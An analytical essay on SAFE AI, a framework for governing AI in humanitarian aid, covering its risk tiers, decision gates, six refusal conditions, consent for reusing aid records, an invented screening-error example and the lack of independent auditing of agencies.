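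A defender of the rule could answer that errors are hardest to notice in the first days of a disaster, and that the agency can still send help without AI. This is a good answer if the older methods work nearly as well. If they are much slower, following the rule could lead to deaths, and the text includes no exception for that case.

### Whether people who depend on aid can refuse

Consent to data collection means little if people must give it to get food. Tech Policy Press' *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems* describes the World Food Programme's use of a biometric system called SCOPE in Bidi Bidi, a settlement in Uganda with more than 270,000 South Sudanese refugees. Many refugees said they felt compelled to give their biometric data.

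SAFE AI gives agencies a reason not to use AI when it would seriously affect people who cannot opt out and the agency cannot reduce that effect. It also says people should be able to withdraw from unexpected uses of their data without penalty. Its model terms for supplier contracts are weaker, calling for a way to opt out only "where technically feasible". Opting out helps a refugee in a food queue only if they can get the same ration another way.

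A collective veto could protect people who are afraid to refuse alone, but a community that depends on an agency may also be afraid to use it. If residents believe they will lose the whole programme by rejecting a system, their agreement is hardly freer than an individual's. Under the guidance, community representatives and the agency should share power equally, but the agency still controls the aid.

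### Abeba Birhane's stronger demand

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies bias in algorithms, gave the keynote at the 2024 event where SAFE AI began. McElhinney and colleagues summarise her talk as arguing that AI does genuine social good only when communities build, control and own the systems meant to serve them. *Power to the People?* (2022), which she co-wrote, had already criticised weaker forms of participation. It mentions a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" but ends with "they profit" instead of "they participate".

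Co-design alone does not meet her demand, because a community can have a say in how an agency uses a system while a company elsewhere controls the model. Lupetti and colleagues cite the idea of a "participatory ceiling", a built-in limit on how far the public can shape AI. General-purpose models have to work across many places and tasks, which makes it hard to incorporate one community's knowledge. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* makes a similar objection to consultation workshops, arguing that they are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, decide how much risk to accept and control procurement.

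In SAFE AI, McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to consider opening the choice of model and data to community decisions, and to write any promised changes into suppliers' contracts. They name ownership among the highest levels of participation agencies should aim for, but do not require it. In the framework itself, they call locally led AI "ethically preferable" and more durable, but decline to favour locally built systems over commercial ones. Locally led and locally built are not quite the same, but an agency could follow every rule in SAFE AI and still buy its model from a large technology company.

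They differ partly in purpose. The SAFE AI paper is written for agencies that already use AI or soon will, and a rule that only communities may own such systems would exclude most of what those agencies can buy today. Birhane questions whether the agencies should be in charge at all. A community that owned a system could stop it without an agency's permission, but the owners would still have to settle who speaks for the community, and the money might well come from the same donors.

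## Deciding whether to use AI in humanitarian aid, and who answers for it

SAFE AI leaves aid agencies in charge of their own systems, so a lot depends on how an agency decides to use AI and who can hold it to that decision. Mazumder and her co-authors address both in their March 2026 briefing on the governance gap and in the framework. No source attributes any of these joint positions to her alone.

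### The governance gap

McElhinney and colleagues argue in the briefing that AI already influences who receives aid, but that the aid sector has no shared way to govern those decisions. General rules such as the EU's AI Act are poorly suited to war zones, because people there have few ways to complain and often cannot see the systems that affect them.

According to the briefing, single agencies cannot close this gap because even the most capable agency cannot independently verify its own claims, give outside partners assurance, or settle who is accountable when it buys a system whose workings it cannot fully see. Smaller agencies are even less likely to manage alone.

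An agency could partly solve the verification problem by hiring an outside auditor, but it would be paying the auditor and choosing the criteria, and donors could not easily compare the result with another agency's. The argument therefore best supports a common standard.

Surveys confirm that rules lag behind use. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026* reports that local organisations are the heaviest daily users of AI, but only 13 per cent have a formal AI policy, compared with 39 per cent of UN agencies. In sub-Saharan Africa, half of respondents use AI daily and 19 per cent report having a policy, according to Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Humanitarian AI January 2026 pulse survey research briefing note* (2026), which also calls for common standards. These figures don't show how often AI decides who gets aid, and much of the use is probably office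 work. In a survey described in Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the humanitarian and nonprofit sectors' AI governance crisis*, staff had almost always chosen commercial products such as ChatGPT for themselves.

There is some anecdotal evidence of harm. Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told a panel in Geneva that "bad things have already happened" and that the sector is "very bad at tracking" them. CDAC Network's *Governance, procurement and the frontline* gives one of his examples, in which a supplier's routine update turned a rule-based helpline chatbot into an AI system and the organisation running the helpline had to shut it down.

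### Tiers, stages and gates

In their summary of version 1.2, McElhinney and colleagues describe the same three risk tiers, four stages and decision gates as before, but do not list what they changed. The details below come from version 1.1.

An agency starts by placing the proposed use in a tier.

| Tier | Kind of use | Main requirements | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Baseline | Mainly internal, advisory and easy to reverse | Short Impact Assessment, short Transparency Card | 1 to 2 days |
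| 2: Enhanced | Shapes priorities, targeting or operations, with human oversight | Full assessment and card, technical checks, some co-design | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3: High-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Tier 2 requirements plus full co-design and ongoing monitoring | Varies |

The tier depends on the risk, whatever the size of the agency. Translating a report is usually Tier 1, but an error in live translation during medical triage could kill someone. Agencies should choose the higher tier when unsure, and reconsider the tier whenever the model, the data or the setting changes.

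The project then goes through four stages, each with a gate where the agency formally decides whether to continue:

1. In problem definition, the team describes the problem without mentioning AI. At the gate, it has to show that the problem is real, the data are adequate and AI is the right tool.
2. In design, the team chooses a type of system and plans safeguards with the community. The gate is a second check on whether the design is sound.
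3. In development, the agency buys or builds the system and tests it. Before approving it, the agency records what level of performance is acceptable.
4. After launch, the gate stays open. Each review ends in a decision to continue, make an adjustment, require the supplier to fix something, pause or shut the system down.

The Impact Assessment is a set of questions that a mixed team answers in a workshop at the first gate and, for Tiers 2 and 3, again at the second. Some answers should end the project. For example, in the framework's accompanying tools, McElhinney and colleagues set a red line against any system that could systematically exclude a group in ways that nobody can detect and correct.

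The Transparency Card is the running record of all this work. The agency has to publish it before launch, with the name and contact details of the person who can pause or shut down the system. The card should be clear enough for a frontline worker to share with a resident during a routine conversation.

The team that builds a system should not also approve it. An existing risk committee or senior leadership group can give the approval, so a small agency does not need a new body. But the approvers still work for the same agency as the builders. The sign-off instructions also weaken the separation, because they call for approval from technical and programme leads, who may well be on the project team.

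The gates work only if the agency knows it is adopting AI, and in the case of Coppi's chatbot it did not. McElhinney and colleagues therefore advise agencies to list the AI features in software they already use, and to make suppliers give notice of changes. They also want contracts to include a right to audit the system and liability for harmful errors. The agency should treat a supplier's refusal of the minimum terms as a red line. This rule is hard for a small charity to follow with a large technology company, and McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may need to bargain together.

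### Six reasons to refuse

McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to pause, redesign or stop if any of these conditions applies and "cannot be mitigated":

- Affected people have no clear, accessible way to challenge the system or obtain a remedy.
- It is unclear who is responsible for the decisions, for responding to failures or for stopping the system.
- The system reuses data in ways people would not expect, without extra safeguards that involve them.
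- The system would significantly affect people who cannot refuse it.
- Automation would replace essential human judgement.
- The main reason for using AI is urgency, cost pressure or donors' expectations, and not evidence that affected people will benefit.

Efficiency cannot make up for failing any of these conditions. A system that saves an agency £1 million a year still fails if people have no way to challenge it. A benefit is still necessary, and the agency uses the Impact Assessment to set out what benefit it expects, what evidence supports it and whether it justifies the cost.

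This approach is reasonable because simply weighing savings against harm would tend to favour the system. An agency can easily count its savings, but the harm from wrong decisions falls on scattered people whose losses often go unrecorded. The drawback is that the conditions apply only to the AI, and not to whatever the agency would use instead. A committee that draws up an aid list by hand may offer no appeal either, so refusing the AI could still leave people with no way to challenge a decision.

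The condition about people who cannot refuse is the hardest to apply. Its examples include people who depend on aid, lack secure legal status or do not speak the right language, which describes most people in a refugee camp. The authors cannot mean the condition strictly, because it would then bar almost any AI that helps decide who gets aid, and they devote a whole tier to such systems.

Whether people have a real choice therefore depends on what counts as mitigation. An agency could offer the same aid through a process without AI, which would let people refuse AI without losing the aid. Or it could keep the AI compulsory and add human review and appeals, which would make errors less harmful but leave people unable to refuse. The text does not clearly rule out this weaker option, and the agency decides whether it has done enough.

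The condition about pressure is also open to interpretation. Stella Suge of FilmAid Kenya told the Geneva panel that many local organisations see AI as a necessity, because needs are rising while funding falls. If the money an agency saves by using AI will feed more people, cost pressure and benefit to affected people are no longer separate reasons for using it, but the agency would still need evidence that the savings will reach those people.

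Many projects that meet all six conditions could still fail at the second gate, where an agency should not proceed if the system cannot work in the languages the agency needs. FilmAid Kenya communicates in 19 languages, and Suge said that commercial tools support them poorly.

### Reusing aid records

People usually give an agency their details to receive help. McElhinney and colleagues count training or running AI on those records as a new use that the original consent does not cover. The agency has to tell people first, and give them a way to question the new use or withdraw without penalty.

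It is less clear how much agreement the agency needs. The first Impact Assessment calls for a way to tell people and let them opt out, while under the Tier 2 guidance communities should have consented. Suppose an agency messages 10,000 households, 2,000 read the message, and 100 of those object. The agency can use 9,900 records if silence counts as agreement, but at most 1,900 if each household has to say yes.

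Withdrawal is also most useful before training starts. Deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it, and retraining the model may be expensive.

The other danger is dual use, in which someone uses aid data or models for commercial, intelligence or surveillance purposes. AI makes this worse because it can infer sensitive facts from data that look harmless. For example, a model that predicts need from mobile phone records might also reveal who recently fled a particular town. Local organisations are especially exposed because they often hold the most detailed records and have the least capacity to protect them.

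McElhinney and colleagues give the example of a hostile group that uses an eligibility system in a conflict zone to find people seeking protection. Privacy-enhancing technologies could limit who sees the records, but they could not limit how a group that controls the system uses its results. The agency has to consider this risk at the first stage, and should not proceed if the system could put people in more danger and the agency cannot prevent that.

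### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 eligible households apply to an agency for cash aid, and the model it uses to screen applications wrongly excludes 3 per cent of them, or 300.

The system belongs in Tier 3 because it directly affects access to aid. The agency might argue for Tier 2 because staff approve every result, but if in doubt it should choose the higher tier. In Tier 3, the model should only make recommendations, and a human expert should decide.

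At the first gate, the agency has to show that it needs AI to screen applicants and that it has told people about the new use of their records. At the second, it has to show that residents have influenced the design. At the third, it examines the test results for problems that the average error could hide. Suppose the model wrongly excludes 300 of 10,000 eligible households, an average error of 3 per cent. If 500 of the eligible households speak a minority language and account for 150 of the errors, the model wrongly excludes 30 per cent of them but only 1.6 per cent of the others. The project must stop if the agency can't correct this. Otherwise it may continue, and the agency sets its own limit for acceptable errors.

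If one in ten of the 300 excluded households appeals successfully, 30 get their aid and 270 remain excluded. The error rate falls only from 3 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

The low success rate may have little to do with how fairly the agency hears appeals. An appeals process can formally meet the first condition without helping most of the people it is for. Perhaps 180 of the 300 households learn that they can appeal, 60 do so and 30 win. Even if all 60 had won, 240 would still have no aid.

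The agency could help more people by checking the rejections. Suppose the model also correctly rejects 1,700 ineligible households, making 2,000 rejections in all. If staff visit all 2,000 and correct nine in ten of the 300 mistakes, 30 eligible households remain excluded. The agency still saves time because it does not visit the 9,700 households that the model accepted.

The visits matter because reviewers who see only the model's data may repeat its mistakes. People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation. McElhinney and colleagues suggest adding a manual step that makes reviewers examine each result, and having them write a short reason for accepting or overriding it.

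After launch, the agency should formally reassess the system at least every three months, and sooner if there are signs of trouble, such as half of all appeals succeeding. A low number of appeals would not prove that the system was safe, and the authors tell agencies with no recorded incidents to question whether their reporting works.

The refusal conditions are harder to defend if the old method makes more mistakes than the model. Suppose staff working by hand wrongly exclude 5 per cent of eligible households, or 500, and the agency cannot set up appeals against the model. Under the conditions, it would have to refuse the model, although 200 more households would then miss out. A defender could reasonably reply that without appeals the agency might not notice if the model's error rate later rose, but this applies equally to the manual method if it has no appeals either.

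### Who checks the agency

Under SAFE AI, the agency remains accountable even when a supplier built the system and the agency cannot inspect it. CDAC Network's *Risks in humanitarian AI* lists this "deployer/developer asymmetry" as one of its main categories of risk. A named senior person in the agency is responsible, but nobody outside the agency yet checks whether it followed the framework. Agencies monitor themselves, approve their own systems and decide whether to keep them.

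McElhinney and colleagues nevertheless deny that SAFE AI is a self-assessment. They argue that in a self-assessment an organisation defines what good looks like, whereas under SAFE AI every agency uses the same outside criteria and records evidence in a form that others can inspect. This is an improvement, just as company accounts are more useful when they follow a common standard. But agencies still judge their own evidence and make the most important decisions, such as which tier applies, how much error is acceptable and whether a problem can be mitigated. McElhinney and colleagues accept much of this, describing the work at this stage as "transparent but not yet independent".

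Some of their promotional material undermines the idea that someone is clearly responsible. On an earlier project page, McElhinney and colleagues wrote that SAFE AI "distributes" accountability, so that when something goes wrong the question changes from "Why did you do this?" to "Did you follow the standard?" That would reassure an agency's managers, but a family that wrongly lost its aid is entitled to know why, even if the agency followed the standard. The current project page omits the passage.

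The planned second phase, which still needs funding, would create an independent body to audit agencies, free of charge for organisations in the Global South. This body would have no legal power like an aviation regulator's power to ground a plane, so the pressure would have to come from donors. The authors urge donors to make SAFE AI a condition of funding. Donors could probably enforce the standard, but agencies might then care more about satisfying donors than about the people they serve.

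An auditor's independence is harder to establish because the UK Foreign Office, which paid for the framework and now employs Sarah Spencer, also funds humanitarian work that the auditor might examine. Spencer had government ties before the framework was written. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian AI revisited* (2024) describes her as on sabbatical from the British government. The authors disclose the funding and her current post, and there is no evidence that the department influenced the rules. But an auditor funded by the same department would need strong protection from it.

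A more basic objection is that better procedures may not change who holds power. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* describes the risks as "structural rather than technical or procedural". The article does not review SAFE AI, and McElhinney and colleagues also call the problem structural. But their remedy is largely procedural, and procedures would shift power only if someone could make agencies follow them.

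There is little evidence yet of how SAFE AI works in practice. Before a meeting in October 2026, CDAC Network's *Community of Practice* reported "growing interest" in using it but named no adopters. As of early December 2026, no agency is publicly known to have taken a system through all four stages, and no pilot results or independent evaluations of the framework are publicly known.
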